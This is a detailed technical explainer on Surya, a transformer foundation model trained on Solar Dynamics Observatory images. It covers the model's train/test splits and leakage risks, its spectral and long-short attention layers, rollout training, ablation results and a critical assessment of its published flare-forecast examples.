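A fair test uses images that were not in the training set. Setting aside a random sample, the usual method, fails for the Sun because it changes slowly, so a test image might have a nearly identical image in the training set, taken 12 minutes earlier. With this overlap, called leakage, a model could score well by memorizing the active regions in its training images, and the test would not show how it performs on new ones.

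A gap of a few days is not enough. Seen from the Earth, the Sun turns once in about 27 days, so an active region can stay in view for two weeks, disappear behind the edge, and return two weeks later. According to Galvez and colleagues, active regions last between 14 and 55 days. They also tested predicting the Sun's ultraviolet output by assuming it would not change. The error grew for about half a rotation, then shrank. At 27 days, this method still predicted 10 of 14 emission lines to within 10% on average.

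*Explainable AI for Solar Flare Prediction* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of leakage on a flare forecast. A neural network was trained on magnetic maps of active regions to predict flares of class C or above within 24 hours. Its true skill statistic (TSS) was 0.762 on regions that also appeared in the training data and 0.734 on new regions. The difference of about 0.03 is modest, and some of it could be chance because the two test sets, of about 3,100 cases each, contained different regions. The effect on Surya could differ, for example because a larger model may be able to memorise more.

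### Training days and test days

Surya's pretraining used the years 2011 to 2019, and the team divided each year in the same way:

- days 1 to 14 are a buffer that the team left out;
- days 15 to 31 are for testing;
- days 32 to 45 are a second buffer;
- day 46 to the end of the year is for training.

All the test images are from the second half of January, and the training images are from 15 February to 31 December. Training uses about 88% of the days and testing uses less than 5%.

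*SuryaBench* advises separating training and test data by at least half a solar rotation, or about two weeks. The 14-day buffers just meet this standard. A region that comes into view on 31 December will have crossed the disc by mid-January, so the model isn't tested on a crossing used in training.

Despite the buffers, a long-lived region could appear in both the training and test sets, because the Sun's rotation can bring it back into view. The test days from 15 to 27 January fall 27 days after training days in late December, and those from 19 to 31 January fall 27 days before training days in late February. Almost every test image therefore has a training image from one full rotation earlier or later, showing the same side of the Sun. The leakage is probably small, because many regions will have decayed or changed a lot in that time.

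Testing in every year covers both the busy and the quiet parts of the solar cycle. The disadvantage is that every test image comes from the same two and a half weeks of the year, when the Sun's axis is tilted almost the same way relative to the Earth.

Another form of leakage affects later tests. If a researcher fine-tunes Surya to forecast flares and tests it on a day in 2015, pretraining may already have included images of that day's flare, even though the flare labels may be new to the model. Roy and colleagues kept Solar Cycle 25 out of pretraining partly to avoid this problem. Bauer and colleagues tested their fine-tuned copy of Surya only on images from 2020 to 2024 for the same reason.

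### SuryaBench as a public dataset

The papers on Surya and SuryaBench describe largely the same collection of images, which runs from May 2010 to the end of 2024, but they give different figures for it.

| | *Surya* | *SuryaBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Day 46 onwards, 2011–2019 | 2010–2018 |
| Validation data | None listed | 2019 |
| Test data | Days 15–31, 2011–2019 | 2020 |
| Total size | 257 terabytes | 360 terabytes |
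| Missing data | 2.9% | 6% |

The shares of missing data probably differ because the 2.9% refers to HMI's line-of-sight maps, while the 6% also includes times that the team rejected for poor quality. One set of images takes up roughly 600 megabytes, so the full period should come to about 360 terabytes, and the nine years from 2011 to 2019 to about 250. The figure of 257 terabytes may therefore cover only the years used for Surya, although the *Surya* paper gives it for the whole dataset.

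The difference in the splits matters more, because SuryaBench's validation and test years fall around solar minimum. Spaceweather.com's *Time Machine* (2026) lists 77% of days in 2019 and 57% in 2020 as having no sunspots, compared with at most two days in any year from 2011 to 2015. A test on 2020 alone would include very few strong flares and would go against *SuryaBench*'s advice to sample the whole solar cycle. A SuryaBench score therefore means little unless the researchers say which days they used.

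The images are free to download from Amazon's cloud storage under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, according to the dataset's page, *ML-Ready Multi-Modal Image Dataset from SDO*, by Roy, Hegde and colleagues. Downloading them all over a one-gigabit connection would take about a month, so the team also offers a one-month sample on Hugging Face. Separate, much smaller files contain the answers for six test tasks, including flare forecasting.

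### One solar cycle, seen from one side

The training images cover most of one solar cycle, Cycle 24. There are more than 300,000 sets of images, but consecutive sets are nearly identical, and the training days add up to only about 107 solar rotations. They include far fewer separate active regions that produced very strong flares than one would expect from the number of images. Cycle 24 was also weaker than the current cycle, so Surya may now be given images of regions larger or more complex than most in its training data.

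SDO photographs only the side of the Sun that faces the Earth. The Sun turns about 13 degrees a day, so a new strip comes into view at the eastern edge during a 24-hour forecast. An active region there could produce a strong flare before Surya has received a clear image of it. Regions close to the edge are also hard to measure because SDO photographs them at a slant, and Zheng and colleagues left out any region more than 70 degrees from the central meridian.

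Other observations could fill part of this gap. Of NASA's twin STEREO spacecraft, one drifted ahead of the Earth and the other behind it, and together with SDO they could at times image nearly the whole Sun. Scientists can also use sound waves in HMI's velocity data to detect activity on the far side, as Guhathakurta notes. SuryaBench's core images include neither the STEREO pictures nor these far-side maps.

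## How Surya works and how it was trained

Surya uses SDO images from 3:00 and 4:00, for example, to calculate what the satellite should record at 5:00. Each input and each forecast is a full set of 13 channels. Surya is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It contains no equations of solar physics, and its abilities come entirely from numerical weights that the team set by training it on past images.

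A transformer works on a long list of items, each described by the same number of values, and repeatedly updates every item with information from the others. Surya's items are small squares cut from images of the Sun, whereas a language model's are pieces of words.

### From images to patches

The two input sets contain 436 million values, already scaled with the adjusted logarithm. Surya cuts the images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, called patches. The full image is 256 patches wide and 256 high, or 65,536 in total. At the centre of the disc, a patch is about 7,000 kilometres across, a little more than half the Earth's diameter.

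All the data for one square stay together, from both times and all 13 channels, so each patch starts with

2 × 13 × 16 × 16 = 6,656 values.

A linear layer reduces the 6,656 values for each patch to 1,280 numbers. Each number is a weighted sum of all 6,656 values, with the same weights used for every patch. Roy and colleagues point out that this very simple step compresses the data by a factor of 5.2. Some detail is lost, but much of the data is repetitive, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and most of the Sun looks much the same an hour later.

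Since the weights are the same for every patch, the 1,280 numbers don't show where on the Sun a patch came from. Surya adds the location with a position embedding, a pattern built from sine and cosine waves that differs from place to place. Location matters even for a forecast one hour ahead, because the Sun's rotation carries a feature at the centre of the disc about 15 pixels to the right in that time, almost a full patch, but hardly shifts a feature near the left or right edge, which moves mostly towards or away from the viewer.

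### The spectral layers

Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Long waves describe broad features, such as the difference between one side of the disc and the other, and short waves describe fine detail. The Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave an image contains. Surya's first two layers use it somewhat as a sound engineer uses an equaliser, by strengthening some frequencies and weakening others:

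X̃ = F(X)

X̃′ = X̃ ⊙ W

X′ = F⁻¹(X̃′)

Here X is the 256 by 256 grid of patches, each described by 1,280 numbers. F is the Fourier transform, and F⁻¹ is the reverse transform, which turns the waves back into a grid. W is a table of weights learned in training, and ⊙ multiplies each entry of X̃ by the matching entry of W. The weights are complex numbers, so each one can shift a wave sideways and change its strength.

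The result then goes through a further step:

X_new = X + FFN(LN(X′))

LN (layer normalisation) puts the numbers on a common scale, and FFN (feed-forward network) is a small network that processes each patch separately. The formula adds the result to the original X, so the layer only has to compute a correction.

The table W has a separate weight for each combination of the 256 × 129 frequencies and the 1,280 numbers, which comes to 42.3 million complex weights, or 84.5 million real parameters. (One direction has only 129 frequencies because the transform of real numbers is symmetric, so the other half would repeat the same information.) Each of the two spectral layers has its own table, and together the tables hold 169 million of Surya's 366 million parameters, or 46%.

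The design comes from *SpectFormer* (Patro, Namboodiri and Agneeswaran, 2023), which combined spectral layers with attention, the mechanism in Surya's next eight layers. Patro also worked on the team's 2024 plan for a solar model. *SpectFormer* hypothesises that spectral layers pick up lines and edges while attention picks up relations between patches. In Surya, though, the transform works on patches rather than pixels, so the shortest wave it can represent is two patches long, or about 14,000 kilometres at the centre of the disc. Any finer detail has to be encoded in the 1,280 numbers that represent a single patch.

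A spectral layer lets each patch of the image affect all the others with little computation, because each wave it filters spans the whole image. But the layer's weights are fixed after training, so Surya applies the same filter whether the Sun has no active regions or ten.

### Why full attention costs too much

Attention also passes information between patches, but in amounts that depend on what the patches contain. For each patch, the layer calculates three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query of one patch with the keys of the others. The better the match, the more of the other patch's value it adds in. The standard formula is

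Attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V are tables with one row for each patch. QKᵀ contains a match score for every pair of patches. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, stops the scores from growing just because the keys are long. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In principle, a patch on one side of a sunspot group could in this way draw on a patch on the other side where new magnetic field is emerging.

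The difficulty is the number of pairs. With 65,536 patches, there are

65,536 × 65,536 ≈ 4.3 billion

scores. At two bytes each, one such table takes up 8.6 gigabytes. Each attention layer has several tables side by side, Surya has eight of these layers, and an A100, the type of chip the team used, has at most 80 gigabytes of memory. Software can avoid storing the whole table at once, but the chip still has to calculate every score.

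The amount of computation also grows with the square of the number of patches. Patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which the team hoped to try in 2024, would produce 69 billion pairs. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has only 1,024 patches of Surya's size and about a million pairs. Surya therefore needs an unusual design mainly because it works at full resolution.

### A local window and a summary of the disc

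Surya's attention layers follow a method from Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Short Transformer*, which replaces full attention with two cheaper kinds. Short-range attention compares a patch only with those in a small window around it:

A_short = softmax(Q_w K_wᵀ / √d + Δ) V_w

The letter w means the tables include only the patches in one window. Δ is an optional adjustment for how far apart two patches are.

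Long-range attention covers the whole image, but first condenses it into a few summaries:

K̄ = αK, V̄ = αV

A_long = softmax(QK̄ᵀ / √d) V̄

The table α has one row for each summary and one column for each patch, and each entry sets how much that patch contributes to that summary. The layer calculates α from the keys, so these contributions change with the image. One summary might consist mostly of patches from active regions and another of patches from the quiet Sun. The layer then needs to compare each patch only with the summaries.

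SpaceML's *Getting Started*, a guide for scientists who want to adapt the model, lists a window size of 2 and 4 summaries. If a window is 2 by 2 patches, each patch has 4 local comparisons and 4 global ones. That makes 524,288 comparisons in total, about one eight-thousandth of the number required for full attention. Building the summaries adds a similar amount of work.

The saving comes with a loss of detail, because four summaries describe 65,536 patches very coarsely, even if each of the parallel tables has its own four. This loss may not matter much for forecasts an hour ahead, since most changes in an active region depend on what is nearby. The design seems less suited to cases where an eruption in one region sets off another far away.

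The layer brings the two kinds of attention to the same scale, combines them, and passes the result through a small network like the one in the spectral layers. After eight such layers, the decoder produces the forecast. It is another linear layer, which turns each patch's 1,280 numbers into 13 × 16 × 16 = 3,328 pixel values, which cover one square of the Sun in all 13 channels at 5:00. The decoder treats every patch separately, so information can pass between patches only in the ten layers before it.

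### Learning from the next image

During training, the team compared each forecast with the images that SDO actually took. The measure of error was the mean squared error:

L = (1/N) ‖X(t+1) − f(X(t), X(t−1))‖²

X(t) is the set of images at hour t, and X(t−1) is the set from an hour earlier. The function f is Surya, and X(t+1) is the actual set from an hour later. The double bars with the small 2 mean squaring the error at every pixel and adding up the results. N is the number of values in the predicted set, about 218 million. After each batch of examples, the training software calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect L, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce L.

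This method needs no flare labels, so every usable image from the training years can serve as an example.

Squaring gives large errors much more weight than small ones, so an error of 10 units in one pixel counts as much as an error of 1 unit in each of 100 pixels. Roy and colleagues argue that a flare should therefore have a strong effect on the error, because its pixels are far brighter than the rest of the Sun. But flares are small. One that covers 50 by 50 pixels takes up about one pixel in 6,700, so its pixels would have to be off by about 82 times as much as the others to double the total error in a channel. A very bright flare in a normally dim channel might produce errors that large. The slow changes that a forecaster needs to see in an active region before a flare almost certainly would not.

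Half of each image lies outside the solar disc. In their 2024 plan, Roy and colleagues called this empty background a waste of computing capacity. They considered a different kind of network that works on a mesh fitted to the Sun's sphere, but said that such a mesh is hard to design and that researchers know less about how these networks perform at large scale. The choice of squared error causes a separate problem, because it makes a model blur whatever it cannot predict exactly.

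### Why the team chose forecasting over masking

Foundation models for images are usually trained to fill in hidden patches, a method called masking. The first Prithvi model was trained this way. Masking reduces memory use because the main part of the network can skip the hidden patches.

The masked model that did badly in the 2024 trials used shifted windows, a different way of limiting attention to nearby patches. It had to fill in hidden patches and also forecast the Sun 12 to 60 minutes ahead. Roy and colleagues tried hiding between 10% and 80% of each image, without success. They then replaced attention with spectral layers, and the new model gave better forecasts after less training. The spectral layers ruled out masking, because every frequency in a Fourier transform depends on every patch, so hidden patches would corrupt all the frequencies.

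The team changed the architecture and the training task at the same time, so the trials did not isolate the effect of using forecasting instead of masking. A masked model with a better architecture might have done well.

The purely spectral model used patches of 64 by 64 pixels, which are too coarse for many solar features. Adding long-short attention allowed patches of 16 by 16. The team trained this combined version on about four years of images, going through them 20 times. They then compared its forecast images with the real ones by structural similarity, a measure on which 1 means identical. It scored 0.83 to 0.90 in three of the ultraviolet channels and 0.4 to 0.65 in the others. The forecasts had faint patchy marks, which the team attributed to the patch size. Surya is a larger version of this design.

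The team had better reasons than the failed trial for training Surya to forecast. Many of the model's intended tasks are forecasts, and recent AI weather models had learned complex changes in the atmosphere just by predicting its next state. IBM Research adds that forecasting well requires learning something about the Sun's geometry, magnetic structure and rotation, which should help with other tasks too.

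The disadvantage of forecasting is that it makes the last layer local. Each patch ends up with the numbers needed to draw its own square an hour later, while in a masked model each visible patch also has to help rebuild the rest of the image. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that this is a difference of degree, since masked models keep local information too. But no single part of Surya's output would naturally contain the answer to a question about the whole Sun, such as whether any region will flare tomorrow, so researchers have to add a way of combining the patches when they fine-tune it. Roy and colleagues suggest that future models could instead learn by predicting one channel from the others, combined with some form of forecasting.

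### Earlier foundation models of the Sun

Two other groups published foundation models trained on SDO images in the autumn of 2024, one based on reconstruction and the other on forecasting.

Walsh, Gass and colleagues (2024) presented SDO-FM, which NASA also funded, in *A Foundation Model for the Solar Dynamics Observatory*. They trained two kinds of network, a masked model and a variational autoencoder, to rebuild images from a compressed version. The autoencoder squeezes the complete image into a short code and then expands it. Their main aim was to make the archive easier to use. The compressed data take up about 0.2% of the original space, and other researchers can work with them without running the full model.

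Walsh and colleagues tested SDO-FM on four tasks that earlier machine learning models had handled, none of which was flare forecasting. The tasks were estimating the Sun's radio brightness, replacing measurements from the failed part of SDO's EVE instrument, filling in missing channels, and correcting for the cameras' loss of sensitivity. On the first three, SDO-FM matched or beat the earlier methods with much less training. On the sensitivity task, it matched them but took longer. The masked version had trouble rebuilding the 131 and 171 Å channels, probably because of an error in how the team scaled the data. The team concluded that this first version of SDO-FM could only reproduce known results.

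*CORONA-Fields* (2025) later built on SDO-FM to sort the solar wind into types, with the caveat that the version used was trained only on AIA images and so probably captures the corona's brightness better than its magnetic structure. The software also has a second version, according to SDOFMv2's *SDO Foundation Models for Heliophysics (v2)*.

*Solaris* (Abdul Majid, Sittoni and Tudisco, 2024) is closer to Surya. It adapts the design of Aurora, an AI weather model, to forecast eight AIA channels 12 hours ahead from two earlier sets of images. The larger of its two versions had lower errors in the channels compared. In the 211 Å channel, for example, its typical error was 15% lower.

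| | SDO-FM | Solaris | Surya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2024 | November 2024 | August 2025 |
| Training task | Rebuild the same image | Forecast 12 hours ahead | Forecast 1 hour ahead |
| Image size | 512 × 512 | 512 × 512 | 4096 × 4096 |
| Channels | 9 from AIA (masked version) | 8 from AIA | 8 from AIA, 5 from HMI |
| Time between images | 12 minutes | 12 hours | 12 minutes |

The most useful result from Solaris is that it could be fine-tuned quickly for a wavelength left out of its pretraining. Abdul Majid and colleagues had about 9,000 images for most wavelengths but only 987 at 1700 Å, the one they left out. After 25 steps of fine-tuning, Solaris forecast this channel better than an identical network trained from scratch for 775 steps. This supports the basic idea of a foundation model, although it was a fairly easy case because pretraining had included the neighbouring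 1600 Å channel.

The Solaris paper also suggests that the model had formed an internal picture of the entire Sun, including the far side, because it predicted bright regions that were just rotating into view. The evidence for this is weak. The paper illustrates the claim with forecasts for a single date, and the glow of an active region is often visible above the edge of the Sun before the region itself appears. The paper also does not compare Solaris with a simple forecast that rotates the last image.

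Surya was therefore neither the first foundation model of the Sun nor the first to learn by forecasting, although SpaceML's guide calls it the first in heliophysics. Roy and colleagues make the narrower claim that it was the first to learn by forecasting at SDO's full resolution. Surya also uses magnetic maps, which Solaris lacks, and its one-hour step suits flares better than Solaris's 12-hour step, since a typical flare would begin and end between two images taken 12 hours apart. Some flares can still fall between two of Surya's inputs, because it receives only the images at the start and end of the hour and not the four in between.

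### Training in two phases

In the first phase, the team used 128 A100 chips to train Surya on one-hour forecasts. Each chip processed one example at a time, so every adjustment of the parameters was based on 128 examples. The team made 160,000 adjustments, or steps, using about 20 million examples in total. The training years contain only a little over 300,000 sets of images, so Surya went through each starting time roughly 60 times. That much repetition makes it easier for a model to memorise particular events.

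The team gradually lowered the learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the parameters, from 0.0001 to 0.00001. The team also capped how far one unusual batch could move the parameters.

Sujit Roy told NASA that memory was the main constraint. Two sets of images take up 1.7 gigabytes before the model calculates anything, and training normally also requires storing the intermediate results of every layer. The engineers spread the parameters across the chips so that no chip had to store them all. They used 16-bit numbers in most of the network and 32-bit numbers for the input, the output and the Fourier transforms. They also discarded many intermediate results and recalculated them when needed, which saves memory but takes more time.

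A model trained only in this way has a weakness when it has to forecast further ahead. To predict 6:00, Surya needs the images from 4:00 and 5:00, but at 4:00 only its own prediction for 5:00 is available:

X̂(t+1) = f(X(t), X(t−1))

X̂(t+2) = f(X̂(t+1), X(t))

The hat marks a predicted set of images. From the third step on, both inputs are predictions. Unlike the real images from the first phase, these are slightly blurred and contain errors, which can build up from step to step.

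The second phase, rollout training, prepares the model for this. It makes Surya forecast several steps in a row and averages the error over all of them. For two steps, the formula is

L = (1/2N) (‖X(t+1) − X̂(t+1)‖² + ‖X(t+2) − X̂(t+2)‖²)

Because the second prediction depends on the first, training also adjusts the model to make the first a better starting point.

The team trained Surya for 20,000 steps on two-hour forecasts, then for 4,000 steps each on three-, four- and five-hour forecasts, usually on 64 chips. The two-hour stage got more steps partly because longer forecasts take more time per step, and partly because the error on two-hour forecasts was still falling when that stage ended.

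Rollout training mainly helped the longer forecasts. The table gives the mean squared error on the scaled images.

| Forecast | After phase one | After rollout training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.2013 | 0.2017 | +0.2% |
| 2 hours | 0.2274 | 0.2235 | −1.7% |
| 5 hours | 0.2798 | 0.2606 | −6.8% |
| 12 hours | 0.3852 | 0.3165 | −17.8% |

The largest gain in the table is at 12 hours, although the team never trained the model on forecasts longer than five hours. This suggests that Surya learned to handle its own errors in general, not only over the forecast lengths used in training. The error at 12 hours was still falling with each longer stage of training, and Roy and colleagues think it might be worth training on even longer forecasts. They say the existing code could handle forecasts of up to 24 hours on an 80-gigabyte chip. The bottleneck was reading the data, which already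 left the chips idle at times during the shorter runs. A 24-hour example needs 26 full sets of images, or about 23 gigabytes uncompressed.

### What happens when parts are changed

To check their design, Roy and colleagues ran an ablation study, in which they trained several altered versions of Surya. They trained each of these and the unaltered model for 10,000 steps on 16 chips, then measured each one's error on forecasts one hour ahead.

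| Version | Parameters | Memory per chip | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surya | 366 million | 59.0 GB | 0.2198 |
| Attention in place of the spectral layers | 210 million | 62.7 GB | 0.2196 |
| One input time | 362 million | 58.1 GB | 0.2286 |
| More complex input stage, larger patches | 352 million | 55.3 GB | 0.2346 |

The most surprising result came from replacing both spectral layers with ordinary long-short attention layers. The error stayed practically the same, even though the model lost over 40% of its parameters. The smaller model also needed more memory. This is probably because parameters take up little memory when the chips share them, while each chip has to store the intermediate results for its own images, and attention produces more of those.

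The main reason to use the spectral layers is that they reduce memory use by 6%, or 5% by IBM Research's figure. IBM Research also suggests that they may filter out noise, and NASA credits the combination of spectral layers and attention with detecting both broad patterns and brief, subtle changes. Neither benefit shows up in the one-hour error. The memory saving was probably more valuable in rollout training, which is more demanding. However, the layers' tables of weights fit only a grid of 256 by 256 patches, so a researcher can't simply give Surya a smaller image or a close-up of one active region.

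Surya's parameter count is a poor guide to its ability, since a model with 210 million parameters did as well in the same test.

Roy and colleagues describe the local windows in the attention layers as separate in their text but as sliding in a figure caption. If the windows were separate blocks of 2 by 2 patches, half the patches would have no direct access to the neighbour on their left, the side from which rotation brings new material. The spectral layers could make up for that, but the version without them forecast equally well, so the windows probably overlap.

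Using two input times instead of one lowered the error by 3.8%. A second image should help because it shows how solar features are moving. The gain is perhaps small because most of this movement is the Sun's rotation, which the model can infer from a patch's position. With two times, the input layer also has to compress twice as many values into the same 1,280 numbers. Without that extra compression, the gain may have been larger.

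That compression made the input layer an obvious thing to improve. The team tried a perceiver, which uses attention to merge the channels, as Solaris does, but the error rose by 7%. However, the perceiver needed so much memory that the team had to use larger patches of 32 by 32 pixels, each with four times as many values to compress. The simple layer was the better choice on the available hardware, but a perceiver might do as well or better with patches of the same size.

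These runs were all short. If each chip again processed one example at a time, every version trained on 160,000 examples, less than 1% of the number in Surya's full first phase. A design that improves slowly at first could still end up with the lowest error. The study gives only one score for each version, so we can't tell how much the error varies between runs of the same design. A gap of 3.8% or 7% is probably real, but the difference of less than 0.1% for the spectral layers could easily be chance. Because the scores average over the whole image, they can't show which design would be best for flares.

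The team also tested building the Sun's rotation into the model. Because the Sun turns faster at its equator than near its poles, they trained a tiny network of 642 parameters to calculate how far to move each pixel based on its position. The large model then predicted only the difference between this rotated image and the real one. AI weather models often similarly predict only the change from the current weather. For Surya, this approach gave worse results than predicting the whole image directly. Schmude told IBM Research it was "remarkable" that the model did better when it learned the rotation on its own.

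## Evidence from predicted images of flares

Anyone can check Surya's predicted images against the ones SDO later took. To do this, Roy and colleagues measured the average error over many complete images and looked closely at a few predicted images that show flares. The average errors are good evidence that Surya can forecast how the Sun as a whole will look, but they provide very little information about flares, so the claim of a two-hour warning depends on the few flare images.

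### Average errors and the Sun's rotation

Persistence, the forecast that nothing will change, had a mean squared error of 0.594 on forecasts one hour ahead. The 642-parameter network that accounts only for the Sun's rotation had an error of 0.338, and Surya had an error of 0.220 after the short training run in the ablation study. On these scaled images, a forecast that gave every pixel its channel's long-term average would have an error of about 1.

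The rotation network's share of Surya's gain over persistence is

(0.594 − 0.338) / (0.594 − 0.220) = 0.68

Knowing how fast the Sun rotates is therefore enough to achieve about two thirds of the gain. The share is still 65% for the fully trained model, which has an error of 0.202.

Some of the gain comes from smoothing, which reduces error without predicting any change. Persistence repeats the noise in the last image, and the next image has new noise of its own. If the noise in each image has a variance of σ², it adds 2σ² to the error of persistence but only σ² to the error of a perfectly smooth forecast. A bright point that has moved also counts twice against persistence, as an error where it was and another where it is now. Roy and colleagues note that, for this reason, averaging the last two images would beat persistence. The rotation network also smooths a little, because it calculates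 each new pixel from several neighbouring old ones. The figure of two thirds may therefore overstate the effect of rotation itself, and some of the remaining third may be smoothing by Surya.

Surya's advantage is clearer in longer forecasts. These errors are for the released model:

| Forecast | Persistence | Rotation only | Surya |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.599 | 0.342 | 0.202 |
| 2 hours | 0.706 | 0.401 | 0.224 |
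| 6 hours | 0.944 | 0.597 | 0.270 |
| 12 hours | 1.168 | 0.800 | 0.317 |

Surya's error is 41% lower than the rotation network's at one hour and 60% lower at 12 hours. Rollout training explains some of the 12-hour advantage because it cut Surya's error by 17.8%, but that error was already less than half the rotation network's before rollout training began. Surya has evidently learned more about the Sun than how it rotates, though some of what it learned may be when to predict a smooth, average-looking image.

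These scores don't show whether Surya can predict a flare, because they average over all 13 channels and every pixel. Flares are so small that a model could miss most of them and still have nearly the same average error. A score for active regions alone, or for the hours around strong flares, would be more informative, but Roy and colleagues published examples instead.

### When each flare began

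The examples come from 7 January 2014, 13 January 2015 and 15 March 2015. In all three, a predicted image shows a bright patch that matches the real image from the same time. Such a prediction could serve as a warning only if the flare had not yet begun when SDO took the last input image. The GOES satellites' X-ray record shows when the two January flares began and peaked. All times below are in Universal Time (UTC).

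| | 7 January 2014 | 13 January 2015 | 15 March 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last input image | Probably 16:24 | 04:12 | 00:12 |
| Predicted images | 18:24 | 05:12 and 06:12 | 01:12 and 02:12 |
| Flares | X1.2 | M5.6, then M4.9 | M class |
| Start | 18:04 | 04:13 and 04:46 | Mass ejection at about 02:10 |
| Peak | 18:32 | 04:24 and 04:58 | – |
| In the training data? | No | No | Yes |

The 2014 case is the most impressive. NASA showed an input image from 15:24 next to the forecast and the real image for 18:24. Surya needs two inputs an hour apart, so the second was probably from 16:24, which would make this a two-hour forecast. According to Poollicht.be's *Sunspot region AR11944*, the flare began at 18:04 and peaked at 18:32. The last input probably came 100 minutes before the flare began, or 160 minutes if it was the 15:24 image. An earlier strong flare in the same sunspot group had ended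 at 10:37, nearly five hours before the first input, and was in a different part of the group, according to NASA's *Sun unleashes first X-class flare of 2014* (2014).

(Poollicht.be lists the later flare as X1.79, not X1.2. As SpaceWeatherLive's *Viewing archive of Tuesday, 7 January 2014* (2014) explains, NOAA used to apply a scaling factor that made flares look weaker, and newer lists remove it.)

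The flare's X-rays had not yet started to rise when Surya made its forecast, although NASA's caption for these images implied that the flare had already begun. A flare officially starts when its X-rays begin a steady climb, but smaller brightenings in the region may come earlier, so the caption could be right in a looser sense. But if Surya's image is a real forecast, it is more remarkable than the caption suggests.

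The example from 13 January 2015, which Roy and colleagues put at the front of their paper, is much weaker evidence of a warning. SpaceWeatherLive's *Viewing archive of Wednesday, 14 January 2015* (2015) lists an M5.6 flare that began at 04:13, a minute after the last input image, and an M4.9 flare in the same region that ended at 05:10, two minutes before the first predicted image. The predicted images therefore start after both flares and show the hot gas they left behind. The input images may even show the first moments of the M5.6 flare, because the team allowed the ultraviolet images to be up to two minutes earlier or later than their nominal time.

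Other forecasts for the same day started earlier. Surya forecasts at least an hour ahead and the M5.6 flare lasted 25 minutes, so any predicted image of that flare must be based on images taken before it began. For example, the last input image for a forecast of the 04:24 peak was from 03:24 or 02:24. The same reasoning applies to the 2014 flare, which lasted 54 minutes.

The March 2015 images show the Sun at about the time of the mass ejection that caused most of the St Patrick's Day geomagnetic storm. NASA's *Source of St. Patrick's Day Aurora* (2015) links the ejection to a "relatively moderate" flare of class M. The last input came almost two hours before the ejection, and the predicted image for 02:12 shows the same brightening as the real one. The flare may not have started at the same time as the ejection, so it is unclear how early the region began to brighten. The example can't count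 as a forecast because Surya was trained on these images. Roy and colleagues say one would expect the model to have at least memorized such a bright event.

The January 2014 case and some of the forecasts for January 2015 support a narrow version of the two-hour claim, which is that Surya predicted images of flares from images taken before the flares began. The warning time is shorter than two hours because the predicted image shows a flare that is already under way. In the 2014 case, the warning time is at most 100 minutes, minus the time needed to download and process the data and run the model.

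### The brightness plot for January 2015

Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a bright patch in an image isn't enough to identify a flare. For 13 January 2015, they therefore added up the pixel values in each channel, for both the real images and Surya's, and plotted the totals over time. They report that in every channel except 1600 Å, Surya's total stayed close to the real one, including during the rapid changes around 04:24. The 1600 Å channel may have been harder to match because it shows the lowest part of the atmosphere, where a flare's brightening can be very brief.

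The plot joins many separate forecasts into one series. For each forecast, the team gave Surya two real images taken an hour apart and had it predict two hours ahead. Each forecast gives only two points, an hour apart, so following a 25-minute flare takes several forecasts with different starting times. Some times on the plot have two predicted values, one from a forecast made an hour earlier and one from a forecast made two hours earlier.

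The plot combines separate forecasts rather than showing one forecast of the whole morning. Each started from real images, so errors could not build up beyond two hours. The forecasts also differ in difficulty. Those for 04:24 start from images taken before the flare, but a one-hour forecast for 05:24 starts from an image taken at the flare's peak and predicts how the flare fades, which is easier.

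Still, the points near 04:24 are the best numerical evidence for the two-hour claim. If Surya had only copied its input images, its curve would have risen an hour or two late. The evidence is strongest in the channels that respond most to hot flare gas, such as 94 and 131 Å. At 171 Å, much of the light comes from the quiet corona, so the total changes less during a flare and is easier to match. Brightening the wrong region could produce the same total, but the predicted images show the bright patch in the right place.

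The result is more surprising because the flaring region was 70 degrees west of the centre of the disc, close to the edge, where magnetic maps are unreliable. A few hours after the flare, Milligan (2015) wrote in a notice to solar observers that the region was too near the edge to confirm its magnetic class. If Surya found a warning sign, it was probably in the ultraviolet images.

### Could Surya have remembered the flares?

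In an appendix, the team calls both January cases testing data, but they fall in the buffer before the test period, which runs from 15 to 31 January. The cases are 7 and 13 days after the last training images, from 31 December. Roy and colleagues argue that these gaps are long enough that leakage is not a concern. Both gaps are shorter than the two weeks that the SuryaBench team recommends, so the argument needs some support.

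The Sun's rotation implies that Surya didn't train on either region's journey across the disc before its flare. Poollicht.be's record of the 2014 region begins on 2 January, when the region was 75 degrees east of the centre. Two days earlier it would have been out of sight. The 2015 region was 70 degrees west on 13 January, and at 13 degrees a day it would have reached the eastern edge around 1 January. Training resumed on 15 February, by which time both regions, if they still existed, would have crossed the disc again and disappeared behind the western edge.

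Either region could have crossed the Sun's disc in December under another number and appeared in the training images. But an active region changes a lot in a month, and a December image would not show when the region would flare in January. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain the two January results.

### What a few chosen flares cannot show

A bigger problem is that Roy and colleagues don't say how many flares they looked at before choosing these examples. If Surya's images brightened an active region at the right time in one flare out of ten purely by luck, a search through 20 flares would turn up two good examples on average. The team showed forecasts from several starting times for each January flare, which makes a single lucky image a less likely explanation. But forecasts that start a few minutes apart use almost the same view of the Sun, so they don't count as independent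 successes.

The examples also don't show how many flares Surya missed or how many it predicted that never happened, the two numbers that a user of warnings needs most. If Surya often brightens large, complex regions, some of those bright patches will coincide with real flares. The 2014 region had 112 sunspots and was an obvious candidate. Bloomfield (2014), writing to solar observers the day after the X1.2 flare, mentions that a "Major Flare Watch" for the region had begun on 7 January, before the flare. Human experts had already picked out the right region on the right day, so Surya's image would add something new only if its timing was more than luck.

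There is a theoretical reason to be surprised by a clear flare in one of Surya's images. The model learned to minimise squared error, and the best forecast by that measure is the average of all the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. For a pixel that will have the value a if a flare is under way and b if not, the best prediction is

c = p × a + (1 − p) × b

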